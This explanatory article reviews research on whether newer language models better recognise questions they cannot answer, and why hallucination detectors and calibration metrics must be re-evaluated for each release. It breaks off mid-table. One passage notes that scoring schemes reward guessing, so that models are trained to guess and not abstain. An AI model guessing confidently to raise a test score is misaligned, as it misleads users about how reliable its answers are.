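# Do newer language models know better what they do not know, and why must hallucination detectors be re-applied to each new release?

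## What does it mean for a model to know what it does not know?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. In pre-training, the first stage of its development, it learns from a vast body of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, works through problems at length or gives answers that human raters prefer. When a user asks a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No step looks up a fact or checks whether the model has learned it. Some word is always the most likely, so the model can produce a fluent answer even when it lacks the fact it needs.

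Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. A model can't work out a birthday from patterns in other text, so if it hasn't learned the date, it can only guess or decline to answer. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know*, attribute such guesses to the way models generate text word by word, which produces a plausible answer even when the model lacks the relevant knowledge or has misread the question.

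Models sometimes decline to answer, and researchers have found part of the mechanism. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default. An internal circuit pushes the model to reply that it has insufficient information, unless a "known entity" signal suppresses that circuit. The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan activates the signal, but the name of an unknown person, Michael Batkin, does not, so the model declines. When the researchers activated the signal artificially, the model asserted that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention if the model recognises a person's name but has no other information about them.

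### The terms

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) named a model's ability to recognise its own limits "self-knowledge". They tested it with 1,032 questions that nobody can answer, such as whether humanity is alone in the universe, and 2,337 answerable ones. Most users face a different problem, which is that their question has an answer but the model doesn't know it. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) separates these cases, using "model-specific unknown knowledge" for answers that people know but to which the model gives a probability below some threshold, however the question is worded.

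In comparisons between releases, self-knowledge is a model's ability to tell which questions it can answer correctly. A question is unknown to a model if the model does not answer it correctly, so each model has its own set of unknown questions.

The edge of that set is a little blurred, because a model may answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, drawing eight answers per fact in Arabic and eight in English. They labelled a fact known if at least three quarters of the answers were right, weak if at least a quarter were, and otherwise unknown. When they repeated the test with one model and about 5,000 facts, 98.9% of the unknown facts got the same label, but only 59.6% of the weak ones did. A single test can therefore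 mislead about facts that a model only partly knows.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model gives as if it were fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, counts every wrong answer on a factual test as a hallucination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) counts only confident errors, which excludes a wrong answer given with an honest "I am not sure". A new version that makes the same errors as the old one but hedges every one of them has therefore improved only under the second definition. Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know".

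Confidence is a number that expresses how likely an answer is to be right. The model may state it in words, or an observer may compute it from the probabilities of the words in the answer or from the agreement among repeated answers. These measures can differ. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence computed from the internal probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o was a far better predictor than question difficulty of when the model would abstain. The paper treats the model's stated confidence as a second measure, only partly independent of the first.

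A detector is any procedure that predicts whether a model's answer is, or will be, wrong. Some detectors need no training and work by querying the model. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, reword a question and compare the replies. When they asked ChatGPT who wrote the lyrics of an Indian patriotic song, two wordings of the question produced two different names, both wrong. Other detectors are probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activations.

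A model can have an internal signal that it does not know the answer and still give one. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten models just before the first word of each reply, comparing the score of the likeliest opening of an answer with that of the likeliest opening of an "I don't know". The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, but on average the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. The researchers call this a failure of control, because the signal is present but too weak to determine the response. Yona and colleagues, by contrast, point to errors that models make with high internal confidence, and conjecture that much of the information needed to separate truths from errors is missing even inside the model. Both groups may be right about the questions they consider. Nguyen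 and colleagues used questions that lack an answer by construction, such as those about a fact omitted from a reading passage, while Yona and colleagues are concerned with obscure facts, where a model can be unable to tell a wrong date from a right one.

### Three things that can improve

Suppose a company replaces its model and announces that the new one has a better sense of its limits. That could mean any of the following:

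1. *Knowledge.* The new model has fewer unknown questions.
2. *Recognition.* It recognises a larger share of the unknown questions that remain, by abstaining or by giving them low confidence.
3. *Calibration.* Its stated confidence matches its success rate more closely, so that answers it gives at 80% are right about 80% of the time.

These can easily differ, as an invented example shows. Two models are asked the same 100 questions and, to keep the arithmetic simple, neither declines a question it could have answered.

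| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 40 | 70 |
| Unknown questions | 60 | 30 |
| Unknown questions it declines | 30 | 15 |
| Unknown questions it answers wrongly | 30 | 15 |
| Share of unknown questions it recognises | 50% | 50% |

The newer model makes half as many errors, but it is no better at recognizing what it does not know. A user who asks one of the 30 questions it does not know still has an even chance of getting a false answer.

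Suppose both models attach 80% confidence to every answer. The older one gave 70 answers and got 40 right, or 57%, so it was badly overconfident. The newer one gave 85 and got 70 right, or 82%, so its stated confidence nearly matches its accuracy. The newer model is much better calibrated, but its confidence still can't separate right answers from wrong ones because it is the same for all of them. Yona and colleagues give the example of a score that is 0.6 for every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time. That score is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out the errors.

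Real models show the same separations. Aijaz and colleagues compared the 12-billion- and 31-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google. The share of known facts rose from 6.5% in the smaller model to 12.9% in the larger one in Arabic, and from 10.0% to 17.0% in English. A probe that uses the model's internal state to separate known from unknown facts scored 0.92 on the smaller model and 0.89 on the larger one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes saw different samples of facts, so the drop is weak evidence of a real decline, but there is no sign that the extra knowledge made the remaining gaps easier to detect.

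A model can also get better at recognizing what it does not know without knowing more. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Among the questions each model answered, the share answered correctly rose from about 24% to about 46%. Abstaining at random would not have produced this rise.

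A model that is good at recognizing what it does not know is also not necessarily well calibrated. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked 14 models 3,000 questions about invented entities, recent events, very obscure facts and values missing from a document. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined to answer most often, on 86% of the questions, but ranked near the middle for calibration on the answers it did give. GPT-5.4-mini declined only 28%, the second-lowest rate, but had the second-best calibration. A user who wants few falsehoods would choose Claude 4.5 Haiku, while one who wants to know which answers to double-check might prefer GPT-5.4-mini.

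A newer model can be more accurate, less confident and more willing to abstain than an older one, but a later release date guarantees none of these changes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model about two years newer, on a task in which models match anonymous writing samples to their authors. Accuracy rose from 25% to 63%, average confidence fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer in 15 sessions, while GPT-4o never declined. DeepSeek V4, also a recent model, never abstained, and it had some of the highest confidence in the comparison and the lowest accuracy when it saw the samples blind.

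### What an upgrade changes

An upgrade replaces a model with a later release and can involve several different changes. New training data most directly affects what the model knows, since a later cutoff date lets it learn about last year's events. It can also make it harder for the model to recognize what it does not know. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. New data also adds facts that appear only once, which are a known source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues show that, after pre-training alone, a model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear once, we should expect errors on at least a fifth of birthday questions.

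Size also affects how much a model knows. In *Introducing SimpleQA*, OpenAI's smaller models answered fewer questions correctly than its larger ones. A smaller model rarely knows facts that a larger model in the same family does not. For example, 98% of the facts unknown to the larger Gemma model were also unknown to the smaller one. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that calibration, by contrast, hardly depends on size in models that have only been pre-trained, and that even those with under a billion parameters are remarkably well calibrated.

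Post-training can change how a model handles gaps in its knowledge while leaving most of its stored facts unchanged. The same paper compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The pre-trained version and one also trained on example conversations were fairly well calibrated, but a third, further trained on preferences between pairs of answers, was significantly miscalibrated. All three share the same pre-training, so a difference in stored facts is an unlikely explanation. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a general pattern in which tuning a model to follow instructions and please raters hurts calibration even when accuracy goes up. Tests can also reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know", guessing a birthday gives a model a 1 in 365 chance of a point it could not get by abstaining.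 Developers who train towards such tests teach models to guess, but they can also train against guessing, as the SimpleQA figures for gpt-5-thinking-mini suggest.

Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and users can often switch this reasoning on or off within one model, which makes its effect easier to isolate. When Aijaz and colleagues switched it on in the smaller Gemma, the share of correct answers to Arabic questions rose from 8.5% to 11.9%, while the share of abstentions fell from 1.1% to 0.3%. The model knew more but was, if anything, worse at recognizing what it did not know. OpenAI found, by contrast, that its first reasoning models left SimpleQA questions unanswered more often than GPT-4o did. Calibration may also depend on whether confidence is measured before or after reasoning. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning,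 which rewards good outputs, was poorly calibrated before it reasoned, but its confidence after reasoning gave the most useful signal among the training methods compared.

The last change is to users' access to the model. It need not affect the model's self-knowledge, but it determines how much of that self-knowledge others can detect. A probe needs the model's weights, and methods that use word probabilities are unsuited to proprietary models. Şenol and colleagues planned eight comparisons between older and newer versions but could complete only four. One older model, DeepSeek-V3, was no longer available from its provider. The protocol required reasoning to be switched off, but it could not be switched off in two newer Gemini models. GPT-5.5 did not respond reliably enough to score.

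A commercial release usually combines several of these changes, so a drop in the number of wrong answers is not enough to show which of the three improvements occurred, or whether anything besides the model's knowledge improved.

### Two questions with one answer between them

People who rely on these systems therefore need to know whether stronger versions are better at recognising questions they don't know the answer to, and whether hallucination detectors must be re-applied to each release. Outside detectors would matter much less if models reliably flagged these questions, but if they do not, each release brings new errors that nobody has yet identified. Zhao and colleagues had this problem in mind in 2023 when they presented their detector as one for "continually upgrading LLMs".

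A list of the facts an older model doesn't know is a fair guide to what hardly any model knows, but a poor guide to facts that only some models know. Aijaz and colleagues compared pairs of models from different families and found that 75% to 91% of the facts unknown to at least one model were unknown to both. Of the facts one model didn't know, 76% to 99% were also unknown to the other. But these were obscure facts, and each model lacked between 67% and 93% of them in either language, so even a crude list would do well. Known facts overlapped far less, at 16% to 61%.

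Both questions depend on whether a confidence signal tracks changes in a model's knowledge. A signal based only on how obscure a question looks would still flag an obscure question after a new model had learned the answer, and would fail to flag a familiar-looking question whose answer the new model had lost.

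## How is self-knowledge measured, and can two measures disagree about the same upgrade?

To test whether a model's confidence follows its knowledge, researchers ask it many questions, grade the answers, record some signal of its confidence in each one, and combine the results into a score. The choice of signal and score matters because the same answers can show better self-knowledge on one score and worse on another.

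### Where the confidence comes from

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) sorts confidence signals by the access each requires. The table follows its categories and adds abstention, which is cruder than the others because a single reply gives only a yes or a no.

| Signal | How an observer obtains it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
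| Token probabilities | Average the probabilities of the words in the answer | Probabilities from the provider |
| Internal state | Train a probe on the model's activations | The model's weights |
| Stated number | Ask the model for its confidence from 0 to 100 | Text of one answer |
| Hedging words | Have a second model rate phrases such as "probably" | Text of one answer |
| Agreement | Repeat or reword the question and compare the answers | Text of several answers |
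| Abstention | Allow the model to decline | Text of one answer |

A token is a word or a piece of a word. If a model gave the tokens of its answer the probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, the usual confidence score is their geometric mean:

$$\text{confidence} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{1/n}$$

Suppose a model answers with a three-token name whose tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.36, and the confidence score is the cube root of that, 0.71. A wordier release might give the same name with the same probabilities, but after a five-token preamble in which every token has a probability close to 1. The product is still about 0.36, but the score is now its eighth root, 0.88. The score has risen by 17 points although the model is no surer of the name. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes this kind of score as a measure of fluency, which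 is useful only to the extent that fluent answers tend to be right.

A confidence score that a model states is easier to get but coarser. Cacioli cites a finding that more than 78% of replies on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round values, so many right and wrong answers had the same confidence.

Tao and colleagues compared hedging words with these two signals on 80 models, and hedging words did better on both calibration and discrimination. But some small models scored well because they often ignored the instructions. The judging model rated those replies as very uncertain, and many of them were also wrong. An upgrade that only taught such a model to follow instructions could therefore lower its score.

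*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested agreement as a measure of confidence by presenting each fact to 16 fairly small models in five wordings. The share of wordings that produced the same answer was a poor confidence score. Averaging the model's probabilities for that answer across the wordings worked much better, but it takes about five times the computation and requires access to the probabilities.

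That access can disappear with an upgrade. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documentation, the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. In a thread on the company's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported getting some token probabilities from GPT-5.1 but an error from gpt-5.3-chat-latest. A user of Google's forum complained in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that a newer interface to Gemini lacked a setting that the older one had. Anthropic offers an interface compatible with OpenAI's software, but it ignores requests for token probabilities and returns only one answer per request. If researchers have token probabilities for the old model and only stated numbers for the new one, they can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the model or from the way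 they measured it.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose each answer has a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and a grade $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there:

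$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $n$ is the total, and the bars stand for averages within the bin. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

AUROC measures discrimination. It pairs every right answer with every wrong one and counts how often the right answer has the higher confidence. With $R$ right answers and $W$ wrong ones,

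$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{R\,W}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} s_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the right answer has higher confidence, ½ if the two tie, and 0 otherwise.

A model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0, because its confidence matches its accuracy. Its AUROC is only 0.5, the same as guessing, because its right and wrong answers all get the same confidence. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the opposite case, a model that states 100% when it is right and 99% when it is wrong. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, and a user who knew about this habit could catch every error. But if this model is also right 70% of the time, its ECE is about 0.30, because it states 99% confidence in the 30% of its answers that are wrong.

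Upgrading from one of these models to the other would greatly improve the score on one measure and greatly worsen it on the other. Real models are rarely this extreme, but among the 80 that Tao and colleagues tested, calibration and discrimination based on hedging words were nearly uncorrelated.

ECE can also miss calibration errors that cancel out within a bin. A model might give half its answers at 91% confidence and get all of them right, and give the other half at 99% and get 90% of them right. Both groups fall in the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so ECE is 0. Yet the model is more confident in the group that contains all its wrong answers, and its AUROC is only 0.24, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Narrower bins would expose the problem. Kissling and colleagues instead size the bins so that each holds the same number of answers.

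The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A model gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief, so exaggeration and false modesty both cost it something. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, used it to test 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Their point of comparison is a guesser who picks at random and honestly states 25%. The guesser is right a quarter of the time, with a squared error of $(0.25-1)^2 = 0.5625$, and wrong three quarters of the time, with a squared error of $0.25^2 = 0.0625$. The average is

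$$0.25 \times 0.5625 + 0.75 \times 0.0625 = 0.1875$$

Five of the 15 models scored worse than this, so their stated confidence was a worse guide than an honest admission of guessing.

The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, as Kissling and colleagues point out, and it also depends on accuracy. A model that answers a share $a$ of questions correctly and always states a confidence of $a$ has a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, which is 0.21 at 70% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. Lower scores are better, and 0.09 is lower than the best result in *Confidence Bench*, 0.103, even though such a model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If an upgrade lowers the Brier score, the reason may simply be that the new model answers more questions correctly.

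The same formula changes how the benchmark's leading results compare. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was 82.7% accurate and had a Brier score of 0.103, against 0.143 for an equally accurate model that always stated 82.7% confidence. A human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, was 70.5% accurate and scored 0.105, against 0.208 for always stating 70.5%. The two Brier scores are almost equal, but the volunteer's was about 50% below the constant-confidence baseline, while Gemini's was about 28% below.

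### When the model may decline

Most factual benchmarks record an abstention instead of a confidence number. On AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions in fields such as law and medicine, the instructions tell the model that declining is better than a wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, report two scores besides accuracy:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{all questions not answered correctly}}$$

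$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a false answer when it doesn't know the right one. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and an abstention counts as zero. Partly correct answers count in both denominators but in neither numerator.

Here is an invented upgrade, with 1,000 questions and no partly correct answers.

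| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 400 | 700 |
| Wrong | 200 | 150 |
| Abstained | 400 | 150 |
| Net score | 20 | 55 |
| Hallucination rate | 33% | 50% |

The new model gives fewer wrong answers and its net score nearly triples, but its hallucination rate rises because wrong answers fell by only a quarter while the number of questions it failed to answer correctly fell by half, from 600 to 300. On questions like those in the test, a user's chance of getting a false answer has dropped from 20% to 15%, but on questions the model can't answer, that chance has risen from one in three to one in two.

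The table doesn't show that the new model has become more reckless. Suppose it learned the answers to 250 questions that the old model declined and 50 that the old model got wrong, and behaves exactly as before on everything else. That leaves 150 abstentions and 150 wrong answers, as in the table. In that case, the hallucination rate rose only because most of the questions the new model learned to answer were ones the old model had declined. To find out whether the model's behaviour changed, researchers would have to compare the two models on the 300 questions that both fail to answer correctly.

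A low hallucination rate can be just as misleading. A model that declines every question has a rate of 0%, the best possible, but is useless. Its net score would be 0, which Jackson and colleagues note would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. They add that the problem is rare in practice, since every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

The net score also depends on a judgment about how bad errors are. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, a model with a chance $p$ of being right gains $p-(1-p)$ points on average by answering, so it should answer whenever $p$ is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses three points, it should answer only when $p$ is above 75%. A hospital and a quiz team would presumably choose different penalties, so they might disagree about which of two releases is better.

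These scores disagree for real models too. Jackson and colleagues report that Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 26%, while Grok 4 had 39% and 64%. These figures give net scores of about −6 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and about 0 for Grok 4, so Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lower net score despite its much lower hallucination rate.

Telling the model to be more cautious also changes both scores. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Refusal Index, a measure designed to stay the same when only the model's general willingness to answer changes. It is the rank correlation, across questions, between a model's probability of declining and its probability of being wrong. The index is 1 if, for any two questions, the model is more likely to decline the one it is more likely to get wrong.

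The researchers can't estimate either probability from a single reply, so they run the test twice. The model may decline questions in the first run, but in the second it must answer the ones it declined. This shows how many of those questions it gets wrong when required to answer, and how many it gets right. From the counts of declined, right and wrong answers, they estimate the correlation, assuming that the two probabilities follow a joint distribution called a Gaussian copula. When they varied the instructions for five models, the rate of abstention varied by 39% of its average, the F-score (a common measure that combines accuracy and abstention) by 22%, and the Refusal Index by 9%.

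Without the second run, researchers can't tell a model that declines questions it can't answer from one that declines at random. In the invented upgrade above, the old model might have been able to answer 10 of the 400 questions it declined, or 150 of them.

### Comparing models that make different numbers of errors

Researchers who build hallucination detectors often report PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. They rank a model's answers from most to least suspect and flag them from the top down. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong answers that the detector flags. PR-AUC summarises precision over all levels of recall.

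Precision depends on how many answers the model gets wrong. Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and falsely flags 10% of right ones. If the old model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, the detector flags 320 wrong answers and 60 right ones, a precision of 84%. If the new model gets only 100 wrong, the detector flags 80 wrong answers and 90 right ones, and precision drops to 47%, even though it still catches 80% of wrong answers and falsely flags 10% of right ones.

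A detector that flags answers at random gets a higher PR-AUC when the model makes more errors. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* explains that the PR-AUC of random guessing equals the share of positive cases, which here are the errors. It is 0.5 if half the answers are wrong and 0.09 if there is one wrong answer for every ten right ones. The AUROC of random guessing does not change with the error rate. *On protocols and measures for the validation of supervised methods*, which deals with biological networks, tripled the negative cases in a ranked list and found that the precision-recall curve got worse while the ROC curve stayed the same.

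A detector's score can fall from one release to the next while its lead over random guessing grows. In results that Zhao and colleagues published in 2023, their detector's PR-AUC on FaVIQ, a set of factual questions, was 59.65 out of 100 for ChatGPT and 56.26 for GPT-4. Random guessing scored 45.96 for ChatGPT and only 37.67 for GPT-4, which made fewer errors, so the detector's lead grew from about 14 points to about 19. There is no agreed way to correct for this difference in error rates. On GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the lead shrank from about 45 points to 30, while the ratio of the detector's score to the random one rose from 4.8 to 5.3.

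AUROC expresses a probability that means the same thing however rare errors are. On that basis, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) and *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) both reject the argument that AUROC looks too flattering when errors are rare, which is why some researchers prefer PR-AUC in that case. Precision does matter to the person who has to check the flagged answers and now finds that more than half of them are correct, but it can't show whether one model's errors are easier to recognise than another's.

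AUROC is an imperfect way to compare a model with its upgrade, though. Servajean and Servajean argue that it tends to rise with skill at the task itself, since a model with little information about the right answer also has little information about whether it answered correctly. They had GPT-5 and two other models make simple two-way judgments, such as whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and rate their confidence. Across models and tasks, AUROC and task skill correlated at 0.9. To correct for this, they use a method from psychology that works out how skilled an ideal judge would have to be to produce the observed confidence ratings, then divides that by the model's actual skill. For GPT-5, this ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, although AUROC did.

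Cacioli objects that the remedy doesn't carry over to open questions, where the model isn't choosing between two options and the ratio comes out near 1 almost automatically. The alternative is to calculate what fraction of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once one knows the model's confidence:

$$\frac{I(\text{correctness};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}$$

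$H$ is the uncertainty before one knows the confidence, and $I$ is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. Among four small open models answering trivia questions, the fraction $I/H$ ranged from 0.15 for the most accurate, Gemma-2, to 0.30 for the least accurate, a Llama-3 model without post-training.

Abstention causes another problem, because AUROC usually covers only the questions that a model answered. Suppose an old model answers 1,000 questions. It gets 600 right and 100 wrong at 90% confidence, and another 300 wrong at 20% confidence, so its AUROC is 0.875. The new model is identical except that it declines those 300. Its remaining 700 answers all have 90% confidence, so AUROC falls to 0.5, even though the new model has used its self-knowledge to avoid 300 wrong answers. The hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and refusals) falls from 100%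 to 25%. Calibration scores can be distorted in the other direction, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hard questions look better. *Confidence Bench* therefore counts a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence.

Grading errors can also make models appear to differ when they do not. The first two versions of Cacioli's paper used a program that compared each answer with a list of accepted ones, and it often failed to recognize the right name inside a longer sentence. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After the grading was corrected, one Mistral model's measured accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its rank for how useful its confidence was fell from first to third of four. New releases often write more or less than old ones, so this kind of error could easily be mistaken for a change in self-knowledge.

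Finally, the questions may change. When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* replaced the original test, it dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell although the models were the same. If 200 questions that the new model in the table above answered correctly were dropped, its net score would fall from 55 to 44, but its hallucination rate would stay at 50% because that rate doesn't count correct answers.

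### Questions that nobody can answer

Some tests use questions that have no answer, so there is no need to find out what each model knows. The unanswerable questions of Yin and colleagues include scientific controversies, matters of taste, philosophical puzzles and speculation about the future. A model can learn to recognise many of these from their wording. For example, "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" is clearly about the future. But the wording of a question about an obscure person's birthday does not show whether a particular model has learned the date. A release could therefore get much better at recognising unanswerable questions without getting any better at recognising which facts it has not learned.

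The scoring can also penalize a model for recognizing what it doesn't know. Yin and colleagues assume that models know the answers to the test's answerable questions, because Wikipedia contains them, so they count an expression of uncertainty about one of these as a mistake. But GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of the answerable questions correctly. On the rest, an honest "I'm not sure" would have been the best reply available, yet it would have lowered the model's score.

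Pan and colleagues found signs that the two abilities differ in practice. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, five open models had an average Refusal Index of 0.48, and Qwen2.5-72B scored highest, at 0.54. When the researchers mixed in questions whose answer was missing from an accompanying text, the average fell to 0.32. Mistral-Large then scored highest, at 0.52, and Qwen2.5-72B dropped to 0.40.

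Models may be able to answer questions that look impossible. *Confidence Bench* includes 50 questions that its makers call unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each question has four options, so 25% seems the only honest confidence to state, and the stronger models usually stated it. But they picked the right option far more than 25% of the time, so they were underconfident on these questions.

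## Where did the belief that self-knowledge grows with scale come from?

The idea that larger language models are better at judging their own knowledge comes mainly from experiments published in 2022 and 2023. Before then, the usual worry, based on research on image classifiers, was that larger neural networks were worse at it.

### Image classifiers

An image classifier assigns a probability to every label on a fixed list, and the highest of these is its confidence. Researchers found the small networks of 2005 well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that modern networks were poorly calibrated. They compared an old five-layer design with a modern 110-layer one on images from 100 categories. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The modern network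 was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. When the researchers made modern networks deeper or wider, calibration error grew even where the networks made fewer mistakes.

Their explanation, which they did not claim to have proved, is that training rewards a network for giving the correct label a high probability. Once a large network labels almost every training image correctly, it can improve its training score only by becoming more confident. It then becomes just as confident about new images, including some it gets wrong. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities for those images got worse.

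Guo and colleagues also found a simple remedy, temperature scaling. It divides the network's raw score for each label, $z_k$, by a number $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two labels have scores of 3 and 0, the network's confidence in the first is 95% when the temperature $T$ is 1 and 77% when $T$ is 2.5. Researchers choose the $T$ that works best on a set of labelled examples. Changing $T$ doesn't change the top label, and when there are only two labels, it doesn't change the ranking of answers by confidence either. Temperature scaling can therefore fix calibration without making right answers easier to tell from wrong ones.

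Four years later the trend had weakened. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that the newest designs were among the best calibrated as well as the most accurate. Within most families, larger versions were still slightly worse calibrated on ordinary photographs, but usually better on heavily distorted ones. For one type of network, 300 times as much pre-training data made no consistent difference to calibration. The researchers concluded that architecture, the way a network is built, matters a great deal. A trend across the sizes of one family was therefore a poor guide to how well a new design would be calibrated. The number of bins used to compute the calibration error could also determine whether more accurate networks looked better or worse calibrated.

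The pessimistic rule did not hold consistently for language either. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) examined BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models, on tasks such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Both were well calibrated on text like their training examples, and on unfamiliar text their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of simpler models. But all these programs chose from a short list of labels, so they never had to produce a fact and could not answer that they didn't know one.

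### Three tests of self-evaluation

The most influential evidence that self-knowledge grows with scale came from Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All four had the same kind of architecture and training, and most of the tests used them without post-training. The comparison is therefore much better evidence about the effect of size than about the other things that change in a commercial upgrade.

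The researchers first tested models on multiple-choice questions, labelling the options with letters and measuring the probability that the model gave each letter. Larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases, and including a few solved examples in the prompt improved calibration further. But a model can do well on this test by comparing the options, even if it cannot determine whether any of them is right. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and showing it examples did not correct this bias.

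Next the researchers had the models check their own answers to open questions, such as trivia questions. After a model answered, they showed it the question with the proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They called the probability it gave to "true" P(True). Without examples, P(True) was badly calibrated and usually close to 50%, though noticeably higher for right answers than for wrong ones. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. Keeping only the answers with a P(True) above 50% raised accuracy, and the gain was greater for larger models.

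This is stronger evidence than it may seem, because larger models had to grade answers that were harder to check. Models of every size found it easier to grade answers from small models than answers from large ones, presumably because a large model's mistakes are more plausible. In these experiments, larger models still graded their own answers better than smaller models graded theirs.

Kadavath and colleagues also tried to predict success from how much a model's repeated answers varied, on the theory that a model answers consistently when it knows the answer. On programming problems, however, this signal got worse as models grew. Larger models solved more problems but often found several different correct solutions, so varied answers were no longer a sign that the model didn't know how to solve the problem.

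The third test measured P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", which is a model's estimate, from the question alone, of its chance of answering correctly. The models needed further training to produce this estimate. For each trivia question, the researchers drew 30 answers from a model and calculated the share that were right. They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict that share. On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter version was very well calibrated, and the smallest models had larger errors.

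They then tested the same predictor on tasks it had not seen in training. The table gives its AUROC for the largest model. For comparison, the last column gives the AUROC for a predictor they trained on every task except the school mathematics problems.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all but school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
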